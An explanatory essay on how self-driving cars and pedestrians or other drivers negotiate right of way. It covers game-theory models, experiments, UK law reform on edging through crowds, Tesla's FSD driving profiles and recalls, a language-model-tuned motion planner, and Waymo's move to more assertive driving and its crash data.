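A self-driving car has no drunk or distracted driver, and its developers program it to obey the law. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to cross "with impunity" if the car can see them and has room to brake. Maclean's' *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* adds that Volvo and Google would want their cars to avoid all contact with pedestrians, because both companies had said they would accept liability for collisions involving those cars. A car that follows RSS also has to brake for anyone who steps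 out beyond its safe distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 km/h with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s².

Pedestrians also have to know which cars drive themselves. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball acknowledges in his paper that self-driving cars will arrive gradually and that people who can't tell them from other cars may keep waiting to cross. Robotaxis with large roof sensors are easy to recognise, but a privately owned self-driving car may not be.

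A pedestrian who recognises the car also has to trust its software before stepping out. With the payoffs above, somebody who thinks the software overlooks one pedestrian in 100,000 should still wait, even if the true figure is far lower. The prediction therefore holds only if people become almost completely confident in the cars.

### What could happen to city streets

Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan in 2050, with cars gridlocked while pedestrians cross wherever they like. Planners could accept this and create more streets for walking, with drop-off points at the edges of commercial districts. Or they could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, adding fences and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly. According to Scientific American, liability for crashes would then fall mainly on pedestrians who broke the law.

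People might also keep driving themselves. Pedestrians would still be a little afraid of human drivers, who would therefore get through the city faster, and commuters might care more about that than about being able to read email on the way. But if many people kept driving, pedestrians would have to stay careful around any car they couldn't identify as self-driving, which would reduce the disadvantage of self-driving cars.

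### Solving the game one turn at a time

In Millard-Ball's account, each player in effect makes one choice. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) spreads the encounter over several turns in a model called sequential chicken. Two players approach the same point along paths divided into squares. On every turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They lose time with each turn, but a crash is much worse for them. They can't stop, swerve or signal, so each learns about the other only from the other's position.

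The way to solve the game is to work backwards from the end. In the following example, each turn carries a penalty of 1, and a crash adds a penalty of 100. The players crash if they reach the shared square on the same turn.

If both have one square left, they crash whatever they do. If both have two squares left, they avoid a crash only by choosing different speeds. The fast player then arrives after one turn and the slow player after two. Let *p* be the probability that the other player goes fast:

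- Going fast costs 1 + 100*p*.
- Going slow costs 2*p* + 102(1 − *p*), because if both go slow, they crash on the next turn.

These are equal when *p* is 0.505, and the average cost is then 51.5. Using 51.5 as the cost of reaching this position, we can solve the game from three squares away, and then from four.

| Squares left for each player | If both go fast | If both go slow | Chance that each goes fast | Chance of an eventual crash |
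|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crash | Crash | Makes no difference | 100% |
| 2 | Crash | One square left each | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | One square left each | Two squares left each | 34% | 33% |
| 4 | Two squares left each | Three squares left each | 41% | 20% |

The players are less likely to crash the further apart they start, because they have more turns in which to end up at different speeds. Politeness doesn't remove the danger, because two players who both keep slowing down get closer without settling who goes first.

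If the pedestrian knows that the car always goes slow, the pedestrian goes fast and arrives first when both start two, three or four squares away. The pedestrian can even arrive before a car that starts closer. If the car has three squares left and the pedestrian has four, the pedestrian goes fast twice and arrives while the car is still one square away. The pedestrian would have had to wait if the car might go fast.

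A car that takes no chance of hitting anyone must go slowly whenever the pedestrian might go fast. A pedestrian who knows this can always go fast, so the car never gets to go first when neither starts with an advantage. Fox and colleagues conclude that when the car and pedestrian can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for both must include some chance of a collision.

This result depends on Fox and colleagues excluding equilibria in which one player goes fast, the other goes slow, and nobody crashes. They exclude these because two identical players have no way to agree on who should go first. A right-of-way rule gives players a way to agree, but it deters a pedestrian who is tempted to break it only if the pedestrian believes the car might not stop.

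Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, also report that the player who would suffer more in a collision yields more often. They point out that this can make it rational for drivers in a hurry to buy a heavy SUV, since others will get out of its way, although the advantage lasts only until everyone else buys one too. They suggest taxes or other penalties to discourage such purchases.

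### How much people mind a crash

Using the model requires an estimate of how pedestrians weigh lost time against a collision. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) first had 16 people play it in pairs as a board game. In some rounds, the first to cross won two chocolates and the other won one, but neither got any if they collided. Players collided more often in these rounds than in those without a prize. In both versions, their choices fitted a model in which they gave almost no weight to avoiding a collision.

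In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues moved the game onto a floor marked with 40-centimetre squares. Nine pairs of people played five games each, with both players starting ten squares from the crossing point. About every two seconds, both players held up a card showing a 1 or a 2 and walked that many squares. In the best-fitting model, about 11% of their choices were random, and a crash was only as bad for a player as losing two-thirds of a turn, or little more than a second.

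Nobody would make that trade with a real car. The players were walking slowly towards a colleague or fellow student in a laboratory, and Camara and colleagues suspect that many treated the game as a race. The experiment shows that the method can extract a value from people's movements, but this particular value isn't useful for a self-driving car.

In *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) had people cross a simulated road in virtual reality while a car using the sequential chicken model approached from 40 metres away. The car could slow down but never stopped, because a stop might last forever and the model only works if every encounter ends. People were much more cautious than in the laboratory games, and the best estimates suggested that they valued avoiding a crash at close to an infinite amount of time.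 Participants also preferred a car that made its decision quickly.

If a crash is that bad for pedestrians, even a very small chance of one should make them wait. But developers can't just program cars to create that chance. Camara and Fox note that a death resulting from a deliberate programming decision might count as premeditated, and they call provoking occasional crashes unethical.

### Discomfort instead of injury

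Camara and Fox propose replacing the small risk of a crash with a mild penalty that the car uses more often. Suppose again that pushing in saves the pedestrian 1 unit. A 1% chance of losing 100 units in a crash would cancel that gain, but so would a 50% chance of losing 2 units to a mild penalty. The car could, for example, sound its horn or show the pedestrian on a video screen. Some researchers have also suggested spraying water.

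Camara and Fox chose to study the option of having the car enter the pedestrian's personal space. The anthropologist Edward Hall described zones of comfort around the body, including a personal zone from 0.45 to 1.2 metres and a social zone from 1.2 to 3.6 metres. People feel uneasy when a stranger comes too close, and Camara and Fox expect them also to move away from a vehicle that does.

Their model divides the space around a pedestrian according to who can still prevent a collision. When the car is very close, neither it nor the pedestrian can. When the car is far away, the pedestrian can get clear without its help. Between these distances there may be a trust zone, where only the car can prevent a collision, by braking. Suppose a car 2 metres wide approaches at 5 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 5 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 1.4 seconds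 to cross the car's width, and the car travels about 7 metres in that time. The trust zone therefore runs from about 5 to 7 metres.

At 1 m/s, the same car can stop in 0.6 metres, so it could creep into somebody's personal space without touching them, as long as they didn't move towards it and its sensors worked. The margin is small, and a person who trusts the brakes may not feel threatened.

A mild penalty also works only on people who notice it and can respond. Deaf people may not hear a horn. Camara and Fox acknowledge that it is unclear whether deliberately making members of the public uncomfortable is legal. They compare it with Facebook's much-criticised experiment in which the company showed some users sadder news to see how they reacted.

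### May a car edge through a crowd?

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommend changes to the law. In 2018 they asked the public whether it would ever be acceptable to program a self-driving car to "edge through" pedestrians, so that somebody who did not move would face some chance of injury.

The commissions cited Fox and colleagues' model and pointed out that human drivers already do something similar, as when a driver with the right of way on a busy shopping street creeps forward until people make room. But it would be wrong to do this when people have gathered around someone lying injured in the road, and software might not recognise the difference. One suggestion was to let the car creep forward only if a person in it took responsibility for doing so.

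The consultation drew 178 responses, according to the Law Commission. In their 2019 analysis, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission counted 125 that dealt with this question. About 60 strongly opposed edging and about 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions.

The question shocked many opponents. Several worried that blind or deaf people and wheelchair users might not notice the car or be able to move in time. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans saw the idea as another sign that transport policy puts cars first.

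Fox gave the strongest support, arguing that a car must be able to carry out a credible threat to make any progress. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, expected edging to be necessary in most city centres. Other respondents looked for a narrower rule:

- The Freight Transport Association would allow edging among people who were walking, but not towards somebody standing still.
- Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished creeping forward to encourage people to move from deliberately allowing contact, which it thought would probably never be acceptable.
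- Many respondents wanted the car to hand control to a person, which is impossible in an empty robotaxi.

The freight association's rule would protect an injured person in the road. But it would also let anyone stop the car by standing still, so the most determined pedestrians would still control when the car moves.

Some companies asked for a new offence of obstructing a self-driving car. Britain has never had jaywalking laws, and in 2018 the commissions said that restricting pedestrians to make up for the cars' shortcomings did not appear justified. A group representing rights-of-way managers added that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk on the carriageway.

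Respondents also asked whether self-driving cars should carry a label. Some developers had claimed that a label would change how people behaved around their cars and stop the cars from working properly. Others argued that people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. If Millard-Ball is right, leaving off the label would keep pedestrians from taking advantage of the cars, but only because they would still fear a danger that may no longer exist.

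The commissions did not rule on edging. They encouraged the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could discuss how road rules apply to self-driving cars, as Singapore had done. In January 2022 they recommended a new Automated Vehicles Act (Scottish Law Commission, *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, 2022).

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and in 2025 the government said it planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it doesn't specify whether a car may edge through a crowd. Since careful drivers sometimes do so, the standard doesn't obviously forbid it. Since 2022, The Highway Code has advised drivers turning at a junction to give way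 to pedestrians waiting to cross.

### When yielding stops the traffic

Millard-Ball sees a possible improvement in city life where Fox sees a vehicle that can't do its job. How much a yielding car loses depends heavily on how many people want to cross. Suppose that pedestrians reach a crosswalk at random and always step out, and that the car needs 5 seconds without anyone doing so. If λ (lambda) is the number of pedestrians per second, the car's average wait is:

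(e^(5λ) − 1)/λ − 5 seconds

| Pedestrians arriving | Average wait at one crosswalk |
|---|---|
| One every 30 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| One every 5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| One every 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| One every second | 142 seconds |

On a quiet street, yielding to everyone barely delays the car and spares pedestrians from waiting, so honking or creeping forward would save little time. If one person arrived at each crosswalk every second, a car that yielded to everyone would take about 24 minutes to get through ten crosswalks. On a street that busy, a traffic light could give the car and the pedestrians turns without threatening anyone, but only if pedestrians obeyed it.

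The table also uses a worst case for pedestrians, who were less obstructive in early trials. Researchers ran automated minibuses in La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece that stopped whenever someone stepped in front of them. After a few days, some people began doing so on purpose. Camara, Dickinson and Fox put the rate at about once every three hours. If each incident delayed the bus by 30 seconds, it lost about 0.3% of its time. This confirms that people learn what the vehicle will do, but a delay this small would not keep it from making progress.

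Robotaxis in San Francisco yield to pedestrians and still carry paying passengers, so yielding hasn't made them unusable there. This doesn't yet refute Millard-Ball, because most other cars on those streets have human drivers, and someone who steps out in front of a Waymo may still face one in the next lane. A single pedestrian can also hold a car in place, as the man who attacked a Waymo in San Francisco did.

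A better test would compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crosswalks, and repeat the count as robotaxis become more common. If Millard-Ball is right, the difference should grow as people learn to trust robotaxis, and grow fastest on streets where few human drivers remain.

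## Tesla's driving profiles: letting the user set assertiveness

Tesla lets its customers partly choose how assertively their cars drive. Its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software, or FSD, steers, changes lanes and handles junctions on ordinary streets, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the car. The driver can choose a driving profile, from one that stays under the speed limit to one called Mad Max.

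### What a profile changes

Tesla introduced three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, in a 2021 test version of FSD, as Not a Tesla App reported. According to the descriptions InsideEVs copied from the car's screen, Chill kept a larger distance from the car ahead and changed lanes less often to gain speed. Average kept a medium distance and Assertive a smaller one, and both could roll through stop signs.

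Tesla later renamed the profiles Chill, Standard and Hurry. According to an older Tesla manual, the driver could also set, as a percentage, how far above the speed limit the car could go. Tesla merged the two settings in version 14, released in October 2025. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), a more assertive profile now has a higher maximum speed, and the scroll wheel now changes the profile instead of setting the exact speed margin.

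The current US manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, gives each of the five profiles one line.

| Profile | Tesla's description |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

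Tesla's profile descriptions contain no numbers and no longer include following distance. Tesla doesn't disclose how far above the speed limit Mad Max will go, how small a gap it will take, or whether it yields less readily at an all-way stop. The car's speed also depends on posted limits, surrounding traffic and records from other Teslas, so one profile can drive differently on different roads. Tesla warns drivers never to assume they know whether the car will stop or continue at an intersection.

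The profiles also change between software updates. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes owners who found Standard too fast and others whose cars drove below the limit in Mad Max. Many owners wanted the separate speed setting back, partly because they have to pay any speeding fines. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, rejected such a setting as an "anti pattern".

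### Rolling through stop signs

The best-documented profile feature is one that Tesla had to remove. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company told NHTSA that its cars could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting. The car did this only if:

- The driver had enabled the feature through the profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
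- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- The car had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that there were "no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only with a clear view. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that NHTSA responded by citing the federal ban on selling vehicles with safety defects. The defect was in the design, since the feature worked as Tesla intended. Most states also require a full stop, according to The Drive.

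Tesla had introduced the feature in October 2020. It met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla disabled the feature in all of them with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

Rolling stops gave the car little advantage over other road users, because the software used them only when it detected nobody to compete with. They saved the owner a little time. If a car travelling at 5.6 mph brakes to a halt and then regains its speed at 2 m/s², it loses about 1.3 seconds, plus any time it stands still. A complete stop gives the software and the driver that much longer to notice a cyclist whom the cameras missed at first, and the cyclist would suffer most from a mistake.

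The problem continued after Tesla removed the setting. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test version of FSD. Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops, driving straight from turn-only lanes and failing to follow speed limits among the reasons.

### Mad Max

Tesla first tested a mode called Mad Max in 2018 and withdrew it after public criticism, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. When Tesla revived the name in October 2025, it reposted a message recommending the mode to people running late. The message, which Stocktwits quotes from a Reuters report, praised how the car would weave through traffic.

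Some drivers soon reported that their cars exceeded posted speed limits. NHTSA contacted Tesla for more information and said that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into traffic violations by 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. The investigation began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

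That investigation may reveal little about the profiles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla that December, covers red lights, driving on the wrong side, improper lane use and railway crossings, but doesn't mention speeding or Mad Max. NHTSA requested 33 details about each incident, including the software version and the car's mileage, but not the selected profile. Without that detail and the distance people drive in each profile, nobody outside Tesla can calculate whether cars crash more often in the assertive profiles.

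Tesla made Sloth the default in January 2026, which slows the car for new owners who never change the setting. But it kept Mad Max, which is still listed in a Tesla manual from August 2026. Australian drivers get only the other four profiles, according to The Driven.

NHTSA is also considering a petition about speeding by Tesla's robotaxis, in which no owner chooses the profile. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and cites no crashes or injuries. The agency has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation.

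### Who gains and who bears the risk

An owner who chooses a faster profile gets all the time it saves but shares the added risk with pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the choice.

Suppose an assertive profile saves its owner 1 unit of time but adds a small chance of a crash, in which the owner and another driver would each lose 100 units. The owner benefits if that chance is below 1%, but the two drivers together benefit only if it is below 0.5%. If the owner saves the time by going first in a game of chicken, the other driver loses 1 unit by waiting, so together they save no time and still face the added risk. Assertiveness saves time overall only if both cars would otherwise have stopped and waited for each other.

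Other owners can respond by choosing faster profiles too. In another invented example, two cars meet. The one with the more assertive profile goes first, and the other loses 1 unit by waiting. If the profiles are the same, each car is equally likely to go first. Each step up from Sloth also adds a risk worth 0.1 units to both drivers.

| Owner A | Owner B | A's average score | B's average score |
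|---|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Sloth | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chill | Sloth | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Mad Max | Sloth | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Mad Max | Mad Max | −1.3 | −1.3 |

When both owners use the same profile, one who moves up a step gains 0.5 units from going first and loses only 0.1. Both therefore end up in Mad Max, where each is worse off than if both had stayed in Sloth. Neither can fix this alone, because an owner who returns to Sloth while the other stays in Mad Max gets −1.4.

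Fines or insurance premiums could change the result. If they doubled an owner's own penalty to 0.2 units per step, an owner facing Mad Max would get −1.7 by also choosing Mad Max and −1.4 by choosing Sloth, so some owners would switch to Sloth.

Nobody has measured such a drift among Tesla owners. Some of them want a slower car, and Tesla hasn't said that a faster profile gets the car through junctions first more often. Bansal and colleagues' merging experiment suggested that a very selfish setting may not benefit the owner either.

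Other drivers also can't see which profile a Tesla is using, so the profile can't work as a commitment of the kind Schelling described. But a mixture of profiles could make Teslas harder to exploit, because other drivers wouldn't know which cars would keep going. Owners of cautious Teslas would benefit from that uncertainty, but only because a few other Teslas would risk a crash.

### Settings inside safety limits and settings that move them

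A profile is easier to justify if it changes the car's driving only within fixed safety limits. For example, a developer could use a model such as RSS to set the same minimum following distance for every profile. Chill could then keep well above that minimum, while Hurry could drive close to it. Other road users would have the same minimum protection whichever profile the owner chose.

Several of Tesla's settings have instead changed a limit. The rolling-stop feature let the car skip a full stop that the law required, and the faster profiles raise the car's maximum speed. In version 15, which Tesla began releasing to early users in November 2026, the car also monitors its driver less strictly in the higher-speed profiles, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). This weakens a safeguard when the driver has less time to react. During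 a two-second glance away from the road, a car travels 63 metres at 70 mph and 72 metres at 80 mph.

Version 15 can also slow down for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel this by choosing a faster profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car no longer slows down there.

European regulators have concentrated on how far users can let the car exceed the speed limit. Tesla doesn't offer the American profiles in Europe. According to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), one function there adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, and another, Speed Offset, lets the driver choose a margin above the limit.

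That margin could originally be as high as 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. In November 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the maximum to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The setting also returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car (Tesla Mag, 2026, *De +50 % à +10 %*), so a driver who wants to speed must choose to do so on each trip.

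The smaller margin matters a lot to anyone in front of the car, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car needs 2.25 times as much room to brake from 45 km/h as from 30 km/h, but only 1.21 times as much from 33 km/h. The driver gives up little, since going 10% faster shortens a journey by at most 9%.

Germany had made the 10% cap a condition of supporting approval across the EU. Sweden wants no margin at all, according to Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, also opposed both speed functions before the cap came in. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives December 15 as a possible date for the EU vote.

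### Turning a passenger's request into cost weights

Researchers are developing settings that users can adjust in ordinary language instead of choosing from a short list of profiles. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), a request such as "I'm feeling dizzy" changes the costs that a motion planner tries to minimise. The paper cites earlier systems that adjusted mobile robots and a racing car in similar ways.

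Their planner generates many possible paths and scores each for speed, smoothness, position in the lane and risk. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the request and rates the importance of each adjustable weight from 1 to 10. It also chooses a target speed. The software then calculates:

weight = expert's default × rating ÷ average rating

Dividing by the average lets a request change the balance between the goals without making all the costs larger or smaller. Before anything changes, the user reads a plain-language description of the new driving style and can approve or correct it.

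The cost of risk has two parts:

risk cost = *w*(soft) × *P* + *w*(hard) × *H*

- *P* is the estimated probability of a collision.
- *H* is 1 if *P* is above the risk threshold, which is 0.05, and 0 otherwise.
- *w*(soft) is a weight that a request can change.
- *w*(hard) is a very large penalty that a request cannot change.

A passenger in a hurry can therefore change how the planner trades speed against small risks, but can't raise the threshold or reduce the large penalty for risks above it. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested several passenger requests in a simulated merge, keeping the surrounding traffic the same.

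| Request | Target speed | Average speed | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be conservative." | 10 m/s | 3.14 m/s | 10.4 s |
| Drive normally | 10 m/s | 3.50 m/s | 10.0 s |
| "I am running super late, be super fast." | 15 m/s | 3.53 m/s | 10.0 s |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 20 m/s | 3.52 m/s | 10.0 s |

Doubling the target speed saved no time over normal driving, because surrounding traffic limited the car's speed. A passenger who approves a more aggressive style could therefore get almost no benefit from it.

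In a second test, the car had to let an uncooperative vehicle pass before merging from a ramp. The researchers told the language model that the car had already joined the lane and faced no immediate risk of collision, which would be true only after the merge. With the resulting weights, the car accelerated too early and hit the other vehicle despite the fixed penalty.

The language model had not lowered the risk weight below the expert's default. It rated risk at 5, the average of its ratings, so the formula left *w*(soft) at its default of 100. A description that put safety first raised the weight to 150, and the car waited. The difference came from the balance between risk and the other goals, so it is hard to guarantee safety by setting a minimum for one weight.

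The large penalty also only ranks paths. If every path the planner generates has a collision probability above 5%, they all receive the same penalty, so the penalty no longer helps the planner choose. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues suggest adding safety filters, which could reject a dangerous path however much a passenger's request favoured it. To work in this case, a filter would have to act while the car could still stop on the ramp.

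## Waymo: from four-way stops to "confidently assertive" driving

A company that sets fixed safety limits for its cars still has to decide how assertively they should drive within them. Waymo has been revising that decision since 2009, when it was Google's self-driving car project. It became a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2016.

### Learning to inch forward

In a 2009 test, one of Google's cars couldn't get through a four-way stop. The Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, a reprinted New York Times report from 2015, explains that the software was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward to gain an advantage. The other drivers got through, so this was not a deadlock. Google's car was stuck because its software applied the rule literally among drivers who did not.

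Google's engineers also taught the car to inch forward. By 2011 they were showing a video in which it yielded according to the road rules but advanced a little if other drivers didn't let it take its turn. Chris Urmson, who later led the project, said the car couldn't drive in the real world without this behavior.

Unlike Schelling's speeding driver, a car that inches forward can claim its turn and still stop in time to give way. Another driver who knows this can push in anyway, but the car leaves less room to get past as it moves further into the junction.

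By 2015, Google was making its cars drive more like people in other ways. Fortune (2015) reports that Google had previously programmed them to brake even for minor threats and never to cross a double yellow line. In 12 of their 16 minor crashes, a human driver had hit them from behind. Urmson described the cars as "a little more cautious than they need to be".

One of those crashes happened in August 2015, when a Google car slowed for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The employee behind the wheel also braked, and another car rear-ended it. According to The Irish Times, Google said that the software might have braked less hard on its own and given the car behind a little more room. On another trip, the car jerked to the right because an oncoming driver was approaching a red light too fast. That driver stopped in time, so the manoeuvre only alarmed the passengers.

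### A bus that didn't yield

Google's software made the opposite mistake on February 14, 2016. CBS News' *DMV: Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus During Test Run* summarises Google's report of the collision to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The car was moving around some sandbags on a city street when its left front hit the right side of a public bus. The car was travelling at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, and nobody was hurt.

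Google accepted some responsibility, because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield, since the car was ahead of it. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror and made the same prediction.

In the game of chicken, this is the outcome in which both go. The car's low speed didn't prevent it. A car that is barely moving can stop almost at once, but only if its software recognises the need, and a bus passing close by leaves little room for a wrong prediction. Google later changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield, in line with Camara and Fox's point about heavy SUVs.

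### What Waymo changed in 2025

Waymo's cars later became known for giving way. In WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), an NPR interview, Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that when a Waymo and another driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other driver go.

In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports that Waymo has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. Waymo's stated aim was therefore to stop its cars from holding up traffic, not to deter people from pushing in.

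Bindley collected several accounts of the new behaviour:

- A driver saw two Waymos zigzag through a two-lane tunnel, changing lanes at the same time.
- At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. It then changed lanes without signalling.
- A man on a crosswalk had only just passed the front of a Waymo when it began to accelerate.
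- A frequent rider said the cars sometimes passed closer to other vehicles than a human driver would.
- Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after it made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker.

One resident had also heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents, but said the company designs the software to respect the rules of the road.

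These accounts describe different kinds of assertiveness. Bindley told NPR that a Waymo that reaches a four-way stop first is now more likely to go first. The usual order of arrival already gave it the right to do so, and using that right makes the rule more reliable for everyone. The Waymo that set off at the same time as the car next to it went out of turn, although that car may already have been holding back traffic on one side. The U-turn may have had nothing to do with assertiveness, since the software could have missed the sign.

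Ludwick gives the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they are also not supposed to obstruct traffic. A person would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. The rider in Bindley's account had once waited in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

No one is disputing whose turn it is here, but passing the truck puts the Waymo in the path of oncoming drivers, who have priority. If the pass takes 6 seconds, an oncoming car at 25 mph covers 67 metres in that time, so the road must be clear for at least that distance beyond the point where the Waymo returns to its lane. The Waymo can pass the truck assertively and still give way to oncoming traffic.

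Heavy traffic requires a different kind of assertiveness, because a car may have to make its own gap. A Los Angeles Times columnist described a rush-hour ride in 2026 in which a Waymo nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left, and other drivers gave it nasty looks. The nudge resembles the probing move in Zhang's merging planner.

Changing the driving style also carries a risk. People in San Francisco had years to learn that a Waymo would wait, and a software update doesn't change what they expect. A driver who still expects the Waymo to wait will go, and the Waymo may go too. The pedestrian on the crosswalk told Bindley that the car's acceleration caught him off guard. Until people adjust, the Waymo has to be ready to brake for them, which reduces the benefit of driving more assertively.

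### Who hits whom

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines the 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 15, 2025 and March 16, 2026, the months when people were noticing the change.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
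| Someone ran into a moving Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear fault | 4 |

Timid driving is hard to blame for 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, because they happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or red light, where any law-abiding driver would be stopped. Only six happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Firmer driving might have prevented some of those six, but could have put the pedestrian or the other vehicle at risk.

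In three of the crashes with a moving Waymo, a car or bicycle hit the Waymo's side at an intersection, and in another three, a driver turned left across its path. These six most resemble a game of chicken in which neither side yields. The crash categories don't show whether the Waymo would have avoided these crashes by yielding more readily.

Understanding AI found that when Waymo's software did contribute to a crash, it was almost always by driving too cautiously. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that the company hadn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but after more than two minutes, a driver trying to do the same hit a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained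 of back pain.

In another case, a Waymo turning right in Palo Alto stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was crossing against a red light. The cyclist rode into the car's side. The crash might not have happened if the car had kept moving. As in the Cruise crash in San Francisco, yielding became dangerous because the car stopped in the other person's path.

The main exception was in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school during drop-off time. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, more quickly than a person could have. Understanding AI leaves open whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school, but the question isn't about who should have gone first.

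### Comparisons with human drivers

A car that rarely causes crashes will mostly be in crashes that other people cause, so a high share of rear-end hits doesn't necessarily mean it gets hit often. Rates per mile are more informative, and *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, provides them for Waymo.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a comparison limited to crashes serious enough that people would probably have reported them to the police, because self-driving companies have to report even minor bumps, which human drivers often don't. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

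*Rise of the machines* reports that Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones. The data cover 2021 to 2024, when the cars were still known for politeness. Their caution may have contributed to some rear-end crashes, but it didn't make them more frequent than they are for human drivers. The case for firmer driving therefore rests mainly on keeping traffic moving, as Ludwick said.

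Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out several limits of the comparison. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's cars didn't use highways during the study and kept mostly to slower streets. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven few miles, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo's own comparison is more recent and covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). When Bindley wrote about the change in late 2025, Waymo had reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and driven about 100 million miles.

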